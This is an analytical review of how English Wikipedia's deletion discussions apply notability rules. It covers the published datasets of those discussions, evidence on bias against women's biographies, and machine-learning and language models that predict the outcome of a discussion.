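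Two findings about notability that Mayfield and Black call contradictory could both be true, because a vote can succeed by getting an article either kept or deleted. In their account, Joyce and colleagues found that votes citing notability were more likely to succeed, while Xiao's group found no significant correlation between a discussion's outcome and the share of its citations that concerned notability. Suppose five editors cite the guideline to delete an article about a company, five cite it in another discussion to keep an article about a bridge, and all ten get their way. Every vote citing notability has succeeded, but the share of such citations is the same in both discussions, so it cannot predict which article survives. Later work on a much larger set of discussions, described in a later section, measured the success of individual policy citations directly.

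### Kinds of gap between text and practice

The departures from the written guidelines differ in what an agent would have to learn.

Custom often fills in the meaning of a vague term. According to Wikipedia's common outcomes essay, articles on mayors of cities of "at least regional prominence" have usually been kept, while being mayor of a small town is not enough. City councillors from Toronto, Chicago, Tokyo and London have fared better than those from elsewhere. For academics, a rough rule is that full professors at research universities are usually notable and assistant professors usually aren't. These customs are compatible with the guidelines and supply a sense of proportion that the guidelines lack. An agent could learn a fair amount of this just by reading the essay.

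Under a topic-wide habit, like the one for schools, editors treat a whole class of subjects the same way, with little regard to the sources for each. A model trained on old discussions would learn such a habit very easily, since it would only need to detect the word "school". But it would make serious mistakes once the community abandoned the habit.

Editors sometimes stop enforcing a rule, or enforce it only weakly. The old criterion for footballers seems to be an example. News events are a milder case. Despite the notability guideline's caution about brief bursts of coverage, deletion discussions about breaking news often end without consensus, so the articles stay. Too few editors agree on applying the rule while a story is fresh, though nobody has decided to suspend it. An agent that applied the guideline literally would expect more deletions than occur.

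Editors may also require more than a written rule does. The general notability guideline does not exclude local sources, but when someone argues that a town councillor is notable because of unusual press attention, editors expect some coverage from outside the area. An article that relies only on local newspapers can therefore meet the wording of the guideline and still be judged non-notable.

*Notable enough?* (2023), a study of deletion in the German-language Wikipedia in 2020, found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion more often than men's and argued about them more, but did not delete them more often. Neither missing notability criteria, nor a lack of external sources, nor a few misogynistic users seemed to explain the difference. If editors were asking more of these biographies than the rules require, they did so when choosing which articles to challenge. An agent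 that learned only from final deletion decisions would miss this pattern, and one trained on human nominations to nominate articles might reproduce it.

### Could differing sources explain it all?

A sceptic can accept all these patterns and deny that an unwritten norm explains them. Some subjects attract better sources than others, so a uniform rule will produce different results across topics. On this view, editors keep articles on S&P 500 companies because business journalists write about them, and delete articles on corner shops because nobody does. They kept articles on schools because they reasonably guessed that local newspapers had covered them. Wikipedia's high schools essay similarly argues that some schools qualify, and that it is equally unsupported to claim that all are notable or that none are. Even exceptions are part of the written system, since guidelines allow them and "Ignore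 all rules" is a policy.

Editors following the written guidelines probably explains much of the variation between topics. Companies produce many press releases, which do not count towards notability, and editors keep legally recognised towns because the geographic guideline tells them to. Xiao and Askin's finding that most editors appeal to established policy fits this explanation, though an editor can cite a policy for a decision that came from habit.

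The sceptic's view does not fit the schools case well. If editors had only been guessing that sources existed, a thorough search that found nothing should have overturned the guess, but under the custom, proof that the school existed was enough to keep the article. Some supporters also defended the presumption for reasons unrelated to sources, such as recruiting new editors. The sceptic's view also has trouble explaining the treatment of town councillors, because sources about them exist and editors give those sources less weight than the general rule would suggest.

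Even where the sceptic is right, the agent has to know that coverage of an Indian school may exist only in print, or that a failed web search is weaker evidence against the notability of a village than of a software company. Notability under the guideline depends on such facts, but the guideline doesn't list them.

To tell whether editors are following a habit or making a sound inference about sources, researchers would need to compare pairs of articles on different subjects with equally good coverage and see whether editors treat them alike. Schneider and colleagues coded what editors wrote about sources, but a fair comparison would also require knowing what a careful search could have found at the time.

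## What the record of deletion discussions contains and leaves out

Huq and Ciampaglia counted 513,712 deletion discussions on the English Wikipedia between January 2001 and November 2023. Most pair an argument with a decision, which is the form of data that machine-learning methods need, so the archive is the obvious place to train an agent. It contains only what editors wrote while deciding, so it leaves out much of what they looked at and nearly everything they never argued about.

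### The published collections

Mayfield and Black released the largest set of English deletion discussions, with 402,440 from 2005 through 2018. Before 2005, editors formatted discussions too inconsistently for a program to extract them reliably. Each entry has the nomination, votes, comments, usernames, times and outcome, along with any linked citation of a policy, guideline or essay. If an editor types "NBIO" without linking it, the citation data doesn't include it. For their analysis, Mayfield and Black dropped 20,669 discussions with no recorded outcome and 12,179 in which nobody voted after the nomination. In the remaining 369,592, deletion accounted for 54.9% of votes and 63.9% of outcomes.

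Kaffee, Arora and Augenstein (2023), in *Why Should This Article Be Deleted?*, collected single comments instead of whole discussions, each with the editor's position and the policy the editor cited. They kept only comments that cite a policy, which are about 20% of comments in English but only 2% in German and Turkish. If a comment cited several policies, they kept the first. They also merged the subject-specific guidelines into the general notability page, so readers cannot tell from the data whether an editor was applying the rule for musicians or the general one.

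As a check, one person familiar with the English Wikipedia read 100 of these comments with the vote and the citation removed. The reader correctly identified the editor's position 88% of the time, but the policy only 55% of the time. Kaffee and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the large number of policies (94), some of which overlap, and to the brevity of many comments.

*WiDe-analysis* (Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024) provides a toolkit that downloads deletion discussions from any range of dates, and a snapshot of 18,528 discussions from January 2023 to July 2024. With the toolkit, researchers can easily test a model on discussions that closed after the model's training ended.

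Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke (2025), *Wikipedia is Not a Dictionary, Delete!*, followed with a larger collection of nearly 379,000 discussions from several wikis in English, Spanish and Greek. It is less useful for studying notability than its size suggests, because 355,428 of the discussions concern entries in Wikidata, a database of structured facts that supports Wikipedia. One example reads in full, "no description : Vandalism." The English Wikipedia part apparently adds nothing new, since it has 18,528 discussions, the same number as the earlier snapshot. The new Wikipedia material is 3,274 Spanish discussions and 392 Greek ones.

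| Collection | Period | Size | Languages | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayfield and Black | 2005–2018 | 402,440 discussions | English | Votes and outcomes, in two or five classes |
| Kaffee and colleagues | 2005–2022 (Turkish from 2006) | 437,770 English, 8,637 German and 930 Turkish comments | English, German, Turkish | Four positions, plus one policy per comment |
| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2024 | January 2023 – July 2024 | 18,528 discussions | English | Eight outcomes |
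| Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke, 2025 | 2021–2024 for Wikidata, varying elsewhere | About 379,000 discussions, 22,194 of them from Wikipedia | English, Spanish, Greek | Three to eight outcomes, depending on the wiki |

### What the editors were looking at

None of these collections includes the articles themselves. If an article survived, researchers can retrieve the version that editors were discussing, but deletion is the most common outcome, and deleted articles are no longer public. A model may therefore be given thousands of claims that an article has "only trivial mentions" without being given any of the mentions.

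Because the record leaves out the articles, even simple findings are hard to interpret. Mayfield and Black found that articles tend to survive when the first vote is to keep them, but they could not tell whether the first voter influenced the others or good articles attract early defenders.

The sources are missing too, except where an editor describes them. *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions* (XOR'easter and Bayer, 2023) quotes a discussion of a researcher's biography in which an editor pointed out that an *Irish Times* piece mentioned her only once, among many other names, and added, "I cannot locate any significant coverage from reliable sources." A learner can see how the editor treated that piece, but not where the editor searched or which pages the editor opened and dismissed. Those dismissed pages would be especially useful because they would show how much coverage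 falls short of "significant". When an editor writes only "per nom", a learner can't tell how much the editor searched, if at all.

Speedy deletions leave even less of a record, usually just the criterion that the administrator applied. This is a serious loss because many of these decisions are about something close to notability. Geiger and Ford (2011), in *Participation in Wikipedia's Article Deletion Processes*, found that the vast majority of deleted articles were not spam, vandalism or nonsense, but could have passed as encyclopedic and did not fit Wikipedia's standards. Earlier research summarised by Tripodi (2021) in *Ms. Categorized* found that the most frequent reason for deletion was "no indication of importance", which is a ground for speedy deletion. The snapshot from 2023 and 2024 has only 241 speedy deletions, all of articles that somebody had first nominated for discussion.

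A record this short is easy to misread. Tripodi begins with a page about the physicist Donna Strickland that an editor tagged for speedy deletion in 2014, within six minutes of its creation. Tripodi presents the deletion as a judgment that Strickland's work was not notable enough. Bayer (2021) replied in *Gender bias and statistical fallacies, disinformation and mutual intelligibility* that the page's history gives copyright infringement as the reason. A model that treated every deletion as a judgment of the subject's notability would make the same mistake.

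### Why the 64% deletion rate does not apply to other articles

The 64% rate describes articles that somebody had already doubted enough to nominate. Huq and Ciampaglia's data on biographies show how unusual those are. Of 1,975,779 biographies, editors had nominated 84,366, or about 43 in every 1,000. Roughly half of the nominations ended in deletion:

P(deleted) = P(nominated) × P(deleted, given nominated) ≈ 0.043 × 0.51 ≈ 0.022

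So about 22 biographies in 1,000 were deleted this way. An agent that took 64% as the rate for all articles would expect 640 deletions per 1,000. The true figure is probably somewhat higher than 22, because Huq and Ciampaglia could identify a deleted biography only if its subject still had a Wikidata record. But no plausible correction would bring it near 640.

Deletion discussions give a model trained on them no examples of articles that nobody has nominated. Some of these articles are plainly notable, while others are among the tens of thousands still unchecked, so the lack of a nomination doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has judged an article notable.

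Selection can also reverse what a model learns about a topic. Suppose editors nominate village articles only when they suspect the village doesn't exist, but nominate company articles at the first hint of advertising. Of 1,000 village articles, they nominate 5 and delete 4. Of 1,000 company articles, they nominate 200 and delete 100. The deletion rate in the archive is then 80% for villages and 50% for companies, so a model would treat villages as the riskier subject, even though company articles are 25 times as likely to be deleted overall.

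Clearly notable subjects enter the archive mainly when somebody makes a poor nomination, and the discussion may then be about the nominator. An editor nominated the biography of the computer scientist Katie Bouman for deletion two days after it was created. The discussion closed an hour and seventeen minutes later with a decision to keep the article, and according to XOR'easter and Bayer, several participants had called the nomination sexist. An agent could learn from this discussion that the article obviously belonged on Wikipedia, but not much about why.

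### Whose judgment the archive records

Mayfield and Black counted 161,266 people who had taken part in the discussions they collected. Half of all contributions came from 1,218 of them, fewer than 0.8%. Another 124,826 people contributed fewer than five times each and together supplied 5.7% of the material. Most often, a person joined only one debate. Geiger and Ford had already found that a small number of long-standing users dominated the process, and the concentration has increased since. Article authors took part in fewer than a fifth of the discussions in their sample.

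Experienced editors do most of the talking in deletion discussions, but the regulars choose to take part and may not judge as other experienced editors do. People who spend years in these discussions may be unusually strong deletionists or inclusionists, while others stay away. Some of the editors Tripodi interviewed called AfD one of the "most male" and "most sexist" spaces on Wikipedia. One who worked on women's biographies said she would improve a threatened article as best she could and hope it survived, without commenting in the discussion. A model trained on comments would miss her opinion that the subject was notable, which is visible in the article's history.

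Researchers can partly correct for this concentration if the data identify who wrote each comment. Mayfield and Black kept the usernames, so researchers can weight each editor equally or follow one editor's votes across many articles. Kaffee and colleagues removed the usernames to protect privacy. Thousands of comments in their dataset may come from the same person, and a model would count each as separate evidence of what the community thinks.

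### Is the outcome a sound label?

A model that learns from outcomes treats the closer's decision as the right answer, but "keep" can mean several things. Mayfield and Black's analysis reduces outcomes to keep and delete. Huq and Ciampaglia use four classes, but their "keep" includes discussions without consensus, withdrawn nominations, and cases closed for procedural reasons.

Reducing the eight labels in the 2023–2024 snapshot to two would hide differences between the outcomes. The article stayed in 4,833 discussions, which ended in keep, speedy keep, no consensus or withdrawn. About a quarter of these (1,194) ended in no consensus, so a two-label version would wrongly teach a model that editors had found all these subjects notable. Another 3,407 discussions, or 18% of the snapshot, ended in a merger or a redirect. That may mean that the subject falls short of notability, or only that a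 broader article would serve readers better.

The closer may also be wrong. According to Mayfield and Black, *The effects of group composition on decision quality* (Lam, Karim and Riedl, 2010) covers 158,000 discussions from 2005 to 2009 and counts a decision as poor if someone later re-created a deleted article or successfully renominated a kept one for deletion. Larger groups made better decisions by this measure, as did groups that mixed long-standing and newer members. Decisions were worse when the closing administrator was biased towards one outcome.

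The measure usefully relies on later events rather than the researchers' own opinion of each article, but the facts may have changed since the deletion. Editors deleted an article on the poet and scholar Tonya Foster in 2017 because they found that she did not meet the guideline for authors. Another editor re-created it in July 2020, and nobody objected. By then, as XOR'easter and Bayer point out, Foster had been appointed to an endowed chair, which counts strongly towards notability under the guideline for academics. Under Lam and colleagues' test, the 2017 decision would count as an error, although the editors could not have known about the later appointment.

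Some editors expect the article to return. David Eppstein, a computer scientist who often takes part in discussions about academics, says he means TOOSOON as "a ray of hope in an otherwise negative opinion". If somebody later re-creates the article, that confirms his judgment.

Re-creation is common enough to matter. Huq and Ciampaglia matched 87,873 nominated biographies and found 28,244 entries whose current page was newer than the nomination. Some of those pages may correct a mistake, but others may cover new achievements, redirect from the old title or describe a different person with the same name. To keep their model simple, they used only the first nomination of each biography.

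Mistakes that nobody revisits don't show up. If editors wrongly delete an article on an obscure village and its author gives up, Lam and colleagues' measure counts the decision as good. The measure is therefore better at finding disputed decisions than wrong ones. A more useful label would include the date and the sources available at the time, so that a model could learn "not notable in 2017, on this evidence" rather than just "not notable".

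### Biographies of women

The gaps in the archive have complicated a long argument over whether editors treat biographies of women more harshly than those of men. Tripodi collected 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between January 2017 and February 2020, and observed 15 edit-a-thons, events where volunteers write new articles together. Women were the subjects of 17% to 18% of all biographies in that period, but consistently over 25% of those nominated each month. Editors kept about 25% of the nominated biographies of women and 17% of those of men.

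Tripodi treats a decision to keep an article as proof that the nominator was wrong to call the subject non-notable, and concludes that nominators make this mistake more often about women. Although the higher survival rate could be read as a sign that the process works, she argues that rescuing an article takes effort, because someone has to watch the new article, find more sources and perhaps argue in a forum where they do not feel welcome.

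Bayer objected that Tripodi had not controlled for other differences between the two groups of articles. He compared her reasoning to a case at the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. When statisticians looked more closely, they found a small bias in favour of women. The overall rate for women was lower because they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

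Whether the subject is alive could have a similar effect on Wikipedia. In Huq and Ciampaglia's data, women are the subjects of 19.8% of all biographies and 25.5% of those nominated for deletion. Much of this gap could arise even if nominators paid no attention to gender, because editors nominate living people much sooner than dead ones, and women are the subjects of 24.9% of biographies of living people.

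Huq and Ciampaglia tested this with survival analysis, a method for studying how long it takes for something to happen. They followed biographies from creation to nomination, up to November 2023, using a standard model:

λ(t) = λ₀(t) × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

Here λ(t) is the rate at which editors nominate biographies that have reached age *t* without a nomination, and λ₀(t) is the baseline rate. Each X is a feature, such as the subject's gender, and its β measures that feature's effect. With controls for whether the subject was living, recently dead or historical, and for Wikipedia's age when the article appeared, β for women was 0.23. Since exp(0.23) is about 1.26, a woman's biography faced a nomination rate 26% higher than a comparable man's. In a version of the model in which the gender effect could vary between groups, the difference was 20% for living people and 78% for historical figures.

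The age of the subjects explains only part of the gap. The model does not include the subject's profession, the quality of the article or the experience of its author. In the comments under Bayer's review, one editor argued that campaigns to write about women rely heavily on novices, whose articles are more likely to be nominated for deletion, and the nomination data cannot rule that out.

Huq and Ciampaglia also found that editors deleted 45.9% of nominated women's biographies and 52.4% of men's, and that discussions ending in deletion took longer when the biography was a woman's. The direction agrees with Tripodi's result, but Tripodi reports that editors kept 19% of all nominated biographies, while they kept over 40% in Huq and Ciampaglia's data. Their broader definition of "keep" and longer study period probably account for some of the difference, and their reliance on Wikidata may have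 left out many deleted people. They warn that 68% of all entries nominated at AfD are missing from their data.

Even a reliable difference in survival would not show that nominators apply a lower threshold to women. Suppose they apply the same threshold to everyone, but half of the nominated men are unknown musicians promoting themselves, compared with a quarter of the nominated women. If editors delete all the musicians' articles and keep a third of the rest, 17% of the men's articles and 25% of the women's survive, which matches Tripodi's figures without any bias. The example is invented, but ruling out this kind of explanation would require knowing how good the sources were for each person.

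There is therefore fairly good evidence that editors challenge women's biographies sooner, but the reason is uncertain. There is little sign that editors delete these biographies more readily after a discussion. A study of 6,323 discussions about academics, which both Tripodi and Bayer cite, found that articles about women were no more likely to be deleted than articles about men, and the German study described earlier found the same for biographies on German Wikipedia. A model trained only on outcomes might even learn that biographies of women are less likely to be deleted.

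About 20% of the women's biographies that editors merged or redirected went to an article about a man, while fewer than 2% of the men's went to an article about a woman. Wikipedia has more biographies of men, but that does not explain the difference. Huq and Ciampaglia suggest that Wikipedia often portrays women as partners or relatives of notable men. Editors may be adding to this tendency or following sources that already portray women this way.

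To settle the question, researchers need a measure of notability that does not come from the editors. In 2023, Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi tried to build one for academics nominated for deletion, based on news mentions and checked against Google result counts. Their index showed a statistically significant difference between kept and deleted biographies only for white men. They took this as evidence of unequal treatment.

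XOR'easter and Bayer reply that editors explicitly reject counts of search results as a test of notability, and that academics qualify under separate criteria such as citations and senior appointments. The groups also ranged in size from 419 white men to 69 women of colour, and a real difference is harder to detect in a small group. The gap between the median scores of kept and deleted biographies was larger for women of colour than for white men. These objections are sound even though the reviewers write for a newspaper run by Wikipedia's own editors.

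Citation records are a better measure for academics, and they can also cover people who have no article. A review in Huq, Shaw and colleagues (2019), *Special issue on gender gap and gender bias research*, describes a study of American sociologists by Adams, Brückner and Naslund. It found that women and nonwhite scholars were less likely to have a Wikipedia article than others with a similar citation impact. Some of the missing articles may never have been written, in which case deletion discussions contain no information about them.

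## Predicting the outcome from the discussion

A program that only predicts the closer's decision needs little of what is missing from the archive, because the closer mainly judges the discussion, which the archive preserves in full. Researchers have built such programs since 2019. The best are very accurate, but the task is easy because editors state the outcome they want in bold.

### Averaging the comments

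Mayfield and Black (2019), in *Stance Classification, Outcome Prediction, and Impact Assessment*, describe the model that they went on to use in their larger study the same year. It works in four steps:

1. Remove all bold text from the nomination, votes and comments. This leaves masked text, which has the editors' reasons without their "keep" and "delete" labels.
2. Convert each contribution into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar texts get similar numbers. BERT, a language model from 2018, does the conversion.
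3. Divide each embedding by the logarithm of the contribution's length, then average them to get a single list for the whole discussion.
4. Apply logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability.

For a discussion *d* with contributions c₀ to c_N, the calculation is:

φ(d) = (1/N) × Σ φ(cᵢ) / ln(length of cᵢ)

P(delete) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·φ(d) + b)))

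Here φ stands for an embedding, and the program learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from closed discussions.

Averaging discards the order of the comments and the links between a comment and its replies. An objection that somebody refuted therefore counts about as much as one that nobody could answer, although a closer is supposed to treat them very differently.

In another version, Mayfield and Black added the number and percentage of votes for each option. They trained and tested both versions on about 20,000 discussions, keeping the test discussions out of the training data. Using twenty times as much data improved accuracy by less than 1%. The model predicts one of two outcomes, "keep" or "delete". According to the guide to the data, *AFD Decision Corpus* (Mayfield, 2019), any result that leaves the page undeleted counts as "keep", including a discussion that ended without consensus.

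| Input to the model | Finished discussions: accuracy | Kappa | Unfinished discussions: accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority baseline) | 74.0% | 0.00 | 62.1% | 0.00 |
| Masked text, as a list of the words used | 84.2% | 0.58 | 72.4% | 0.39 |
| Masked text, as BERT embeddings | 85.8% | 0.62 | 73.4% | 0.41 |
| BERT embeddings and votes | 93.5% | 0.83 | 79.7% | 0.55 |

The accuracy figures look high partly because closers deleted 74% of the articles, so a program that always answered "delete" would be right 74% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

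κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often the model and the closer agree, and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A model that predicts "delete" for a random 74% of discussions would agree with the closer in 0.74 × 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 0.615 of them. The model with votes agrees in 0.935, so its kappa is (0.935 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) ≈ 0.83, or 83% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For the program that always predicts "delete", pₒ and pₑ are both 0.74, so kappa is zero.

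### How much is just counting votes?

Mayfield and Black's best model used both the text and the votes, but a model that used only the votes was almost as accurate, and the difference was not significant. When the vote was not tied, closers followed the majority in 94.8% of discussions. They almost never overruled a majority of two or more votes for deletion, or of four or more for keeping. The vote was tied in 7.6% of discussions, and closers deleted the article in 66.9% of those.

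These figures show how well the invented program Tally would do if it sided with the majority and answered "delete" whenever the vote was tied:

0.924 × 0.948 + 0.076 × 0.669 ≈ 0.927

Tally would be right about 92.7% of the time, less than one percentage point behind the model that also reads the comments.

The masked-text result is more interesting, since 85.8% is well above the baseline even without the labels, but the labels are easy to infer from the remaining text. In a separate test, Mayfield and Black gave the model the reasons from a single vote and had it predict which way the editor had voted. It was right 82.0% of the time, against a baseline of 63.8%. A much simpler model, based only on which words appeared, was right 81.8% of the time. A comment such as "just a junk article" makes the vote clear without the word "delete". The model failed on comments such as "Per all the above",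 which have no content of their own, and on comments from editors who were openly unsure.

In discussions of up to five contributions, the masked-text model correctly predicted the outcome for 92.9% of the articles that closers deleted but only 71.9% of those they kept. Adding the votes raised its accuracy on kept articles to 91.8%. A short discussion that saves an article often depends on one or two comments, and the model seems to miss what made them persuasive, so reading the argument would help most in these cases.

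Mayfield and Black also had the model forecast the outcome after each contribution to a discussion. Its accuracy with votes fell to 79.7%. Baseline accuracy also fell, to 62.1%, because long discussions supply more test cases and more often end in keeping the article. Even so, the model corrected only 46% of the baseline's mistakes on unfinished discussions, compared with 75% on finished ones. Its forecasts improved steadily as more editors commented.

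### Forecast shift

Because the model can make a new forecast after each comment, it can also show which comments change the forecast. Mayfield and Black call the size of the change the *forecast shift*:

Forecast shift of comment *i* = ½ × Σ |Pᵢ(outcome) − Pᵢ₋₁(outcome)|

Pᵢ is the probability of an outcome after the comment, Pᵢ₋₁ is its probability before the comment, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. If a comment lowers the probability of deletion from 0.74 to 0.45, it also raises the probability of keeping from 0.26 to 0.55, so the forecast shift is ½ × (0.29 + 0.29) = 0.29. Halving the sum avoids counting the same movement twice.

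A discussion's volatility is the sum of the shifts in its forecast. By an early version of this measure, the most volatile discussion in the archive was about "Justin Bieber on Twitter". The discussion drew nearly 100 votes, a rewrite of the article and an appeal, and led to a policy on articles of that kind. Other discussions had similar numbers of participants but low volatility, because they ended in a string of comments such as "Delete. As per nom."

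Mayfield and Black found that discussions ended in "keep" 62.2% of the time when the first vote was to keep, compared with 20.7% overall. They ended in "delete" 84.5% of the time when the first vote was to delete, compared with 63.9% overall. Early votes to keep also shifted the forecast far more than early votes to delete, because the model already predicted deletion. The first vote to delete had its largest effect when it was the third contribution, where it typically contradicted someone who had wanted to keep the article.

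One example is the deletion discussion for an article about a sparsely populated island in the Indian state of Kerala. Two hours after the nomination, an editor voted to keep the article and cited the guideline for geographic features, which shifted the forecast strongly towards keeping. Later votes to delete moved the forecast back, though with little certainty. The first editor then replied in detail with more citations, the forecast tilted towards keeping again, and the article stayed.

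Some of the effect of early comments is arithmetic. A new comment changes an average of two embeddings much more than an average of twenty, and the first vote is 100% of the votes so far.

Votes that cited notability pages were more successful than votes in general, and those that cited the narrowest pages were the most successful. Among votes to keep, the most successful notability citations were to pages on astronomical objects, geographic landmarks and local high schools. In a few fields, including regional football leagues and martial arts, citations to the narrow rules were very successful in votes to delete. One of the most consistently successful editors in the archive, with over 90% of votes on the winning side, would vote early, write very little and cite the relevant rule, such as the one for badminton.

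These guidelines mostly rest on checkable facts, so someone who cites the astronomy page has probably found that the object meets one of its criteria. The citation therefore gives the model information about the subject. The success of the high-school page also fits the custom of keeping secondary schools, since most of the data predate the 2017 decision against that custom.

Votes that cited broad pages succeeded less often. Editors who voted to keep a biography sometimes cited the page on proposed deletion of biographies of living people. Those citations moved the forecast from probable deletion to roughly even odds, but the votes were among the least successful in the archive.

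Votes that cited the snowball clause had the highest success rate and the lowest forecast shift, as expected for a clause meant for settled cases. Citations of pages on spam and hoaxes followed a similar pattern. On average, citations of the civility policy came 26th in a discussion, and citations of the page against personal attacks came 25th. By then the debate had usually broken down, and editors who cited these pages tended to lose.

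"Ignore all rules" also appeared late, on average in the 19th contribution. Votes to keep that cited it succeeded 53.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for all votes to keep, and votes to delete that cited it succeeded about 12 percentage points less often than usual. This contradicts Joyce and colleagues, who found that the policy helped votes to keep. The later result is more reliable because it rests on 1,361 citations from a much larger set of discussions, though the policy may have worked better in the period that Joyce and colleagues studied.

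Across all policies, how often the editors citing a policy won was essentially unrelated to how much the citation shifted the forecast (r = −0.04). Editors can cite a policy and win because the matter was already settled, or shift the forecast with a citation and still lose. Editors who contributed only once to a discussion won more often than those who kept returning, but the first post by a very active participant shifted the forecast almost twice as much.

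None of these results shows that a comment *caused* an outcome. Forecast shift measures a change in the prediction of a model that has no access to the article. Early votes to keep may simply reflect good articles, and similar doubts apply to the other results. Editors who post repeatedly may annoy the closer, or they may keep posting because their case is weak. To separate such explanations, Mayfield and Black suggest looking at ties and at cases where the closer overruled the majority, because the article's quality is less likely to have decided those outcomes.

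A confident forecast can also be right about the closer's decision but a poor guide to whether the subject merits an article. In a discussion about a Canadian magician, the model put the probability of deletion above 99% well before the discussion ended. The closer deleted the article, but it has since reappeared with additional content.

### Eight outcomes instead of two

Reducing every result to "keep" or "delete" removes the cases hardest to predict. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke included them in 2024 by training several language models to choose among eight outcomes. They used 12,963 discussions from 2023 and 2024 for training and another 3,709 for the final test.

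They report *F1*, which combines two measures. *Precision* is the share of a model's predictions of an outcome that are correct, and *recall* is the share of the real cases that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Averaging the F1 scores for all eight outcomes gives a rare outcome the same weight as a common one. A model that always answered "delete" would be right 54% of the time in this test, but its average F1 would be only about 0.09.

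The best of the models they trained in full, RoBERTa-Large, reached an average F1 of 0.58 with the votes visible and 0.52 with masked text. Its accuracy was 79% and 73%. The scores for single outcomes explain the difference between the two measures:

| Outcome | F1 with votes visible | F1 with masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Redirect | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Merge | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Keep | 0.72 | 0.51 |
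| Speedy keep | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Withdrawn | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| No consensus | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Speedy delete | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Masking the votes hardly affects predictions of "delete" but makes predictions of "keep" much worse. Editors seem to use more distinctive language when they want to delete an article, which would also explain why the 2019 model had trouble with short discussions that ended in the article being kept.

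"No consensus" is hard to predict for a different reason. When a discussion ended that way, the model's answers were split almost evenly between "no consensus", "delete" and "keep". Such discussions contain good arguments on both sides, but so do many in which the closer finds a consensus. The difference is how much agreement the closer requires, which the model can't learn from the editors' comments. Showing the model the votes did not help, because a six-to-four split may be closed as either consensus or no consensus.

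A forecast may depend on who closes the discussion. Gao and Ji found that on the Chinese Wikipedia, one closer made up to 89.9% of the substantive decisions in a single year. A model trained on that year's outcomes would largely reflect that person's habits.

Other errors came from procedural distinctions. With the votes masked, the model often predicted ordinary deletion when the result was speedy deletion, because editors give similar reasons for both. It also confused withdrawn nominations with decisions to keep.

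In 2025 Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke tried SetFit, a method that needs few labelled examples because it learns from pairs of them. After training on just 100 discussions, it reached an F1 of 0.65 with votes and 0.57 without, better than RoBERTa-Large trained on the full set. They did not repeat the training with other samples, so the exact scores may partly reflect chance. But if 100 examples are nearly enough, the model is probably relying on a few obvious cues.

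They also tested whether a model trained on one wiki works on another, this time with only "keep" and "delete" as outcomes and with the votes visible. A model trained on the English Wikipedia scored 0.76 there but only 0.43 on discussions of entries in Wikidata, the structured database. A model trained on the Wikidata discussions scored 0.89 on them and 0.63 on the English Wikipedia. So even with the votes visible, the models learn something specific to the wiki they were trained on.

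The results for two smaller sites are hard to interpret. The Wikipedia model predicted Wikinews outcomes better than the model trained on Wikinews (0.44 to 0.35), but that test had only 19 discussions. On Wikiquote, the Wikipedia model scored 0.07. Random guessing between two options would normally score higher, which suggests that Wikipedia and Wikiquote format or label their discussions differently.

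In Spanish, a multilingual model scored 0.88 with votes and 0.85 with masked text. Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke take the small drop as a sign that Spanish editors state their position more explicitly. But SetFit fell from 0.90 to 0.61 on the same discussions, so the language may not fully explain the result. The Greek scores were lower, but there were only 274 discussions to train on. The Spanish and Greek models also had fewer possible outcomes to predict than the English one, so their scores can't be used to compare how predictable the communities are.

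### Predicting an editor's vote and policy

Kaffee and colleagues removed the vote and the policy citation from each comment and trained models to predict them. In English, the best model identified whether an editor wanted to keep, delete or merge an article, or was only commenting, with an average F1 of 0.80. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 0.19. The best scores for German and Turkish, which had far less data, were 0.51 and 0.54. Many of the strongest cues were other ways of stating the vote, such as "not enough" for "delete".

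The best English model correctly predicted which policy a comment cited 77% of the time, compared with 55% for a human reader. The human score is a weak baseline, because always answering "notability" would also have been right 55% of the time. The model had also learned from 372,033 training comments how often editors cite each page.

Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke reduced the list to the ten most common policies and reached 86%, but notability then accounted for 70% of the comments. Their model tended to mistake other policies for notability or for "What Wikipedia is not", which overlaps with several narrower rules. These models predict which page an editor cited and do not assess whether the citation was appropriate.

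### A current language model

Unlike the models described so far, which needed examples of deletion discussions, large language models can attempt to predict outcomes from instructions alone. In the 2024 tests, Borkakoty and Espinosa-Anke asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, to choose among the eight outcomes with the votes visible. It was right 76% of the time, close to RoBERTa-Large's 79%, but its average F1 was only 0.40. Giving it some examples raised that to 0.45. It could recognise deletions but did much worse on the rarer outcomes.

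In November 2026, Han, Xiong and Ma, in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent Chinese model, on 250 discussions from Mayfield and Black's collection, without training it for the task. For each discussion, they wrote one statement giving the true outcome and one giving a false outcome, chosen at random from "keep", "delete", "merge" and "redirect". The model had to say whether each statement was true, and it was right about 487 of the 500 (97.4%).

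The researchers mainly wanted to know whether a formal map of the arguments for and against an outcome would improve such judgments. For deletion discussions it made almost no difference. Their own method gave two more correct answers, for a score of 97.8%, and a commercial model built to choose between fixed options scored the same. An older method, in which the model generates its own supporting and opposing arguments, scored 87.4% at best. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering directly scored between 58% and 77% on the study's five other kinds of debate, which included predicting whether a reply had changed someone's mind and whether a petitioner had won in the US Supreme Court. Speakers in such debates are trying to persuade somebody else, while the people arguing in a deletion discussion are usually also the majority that the closer follows.

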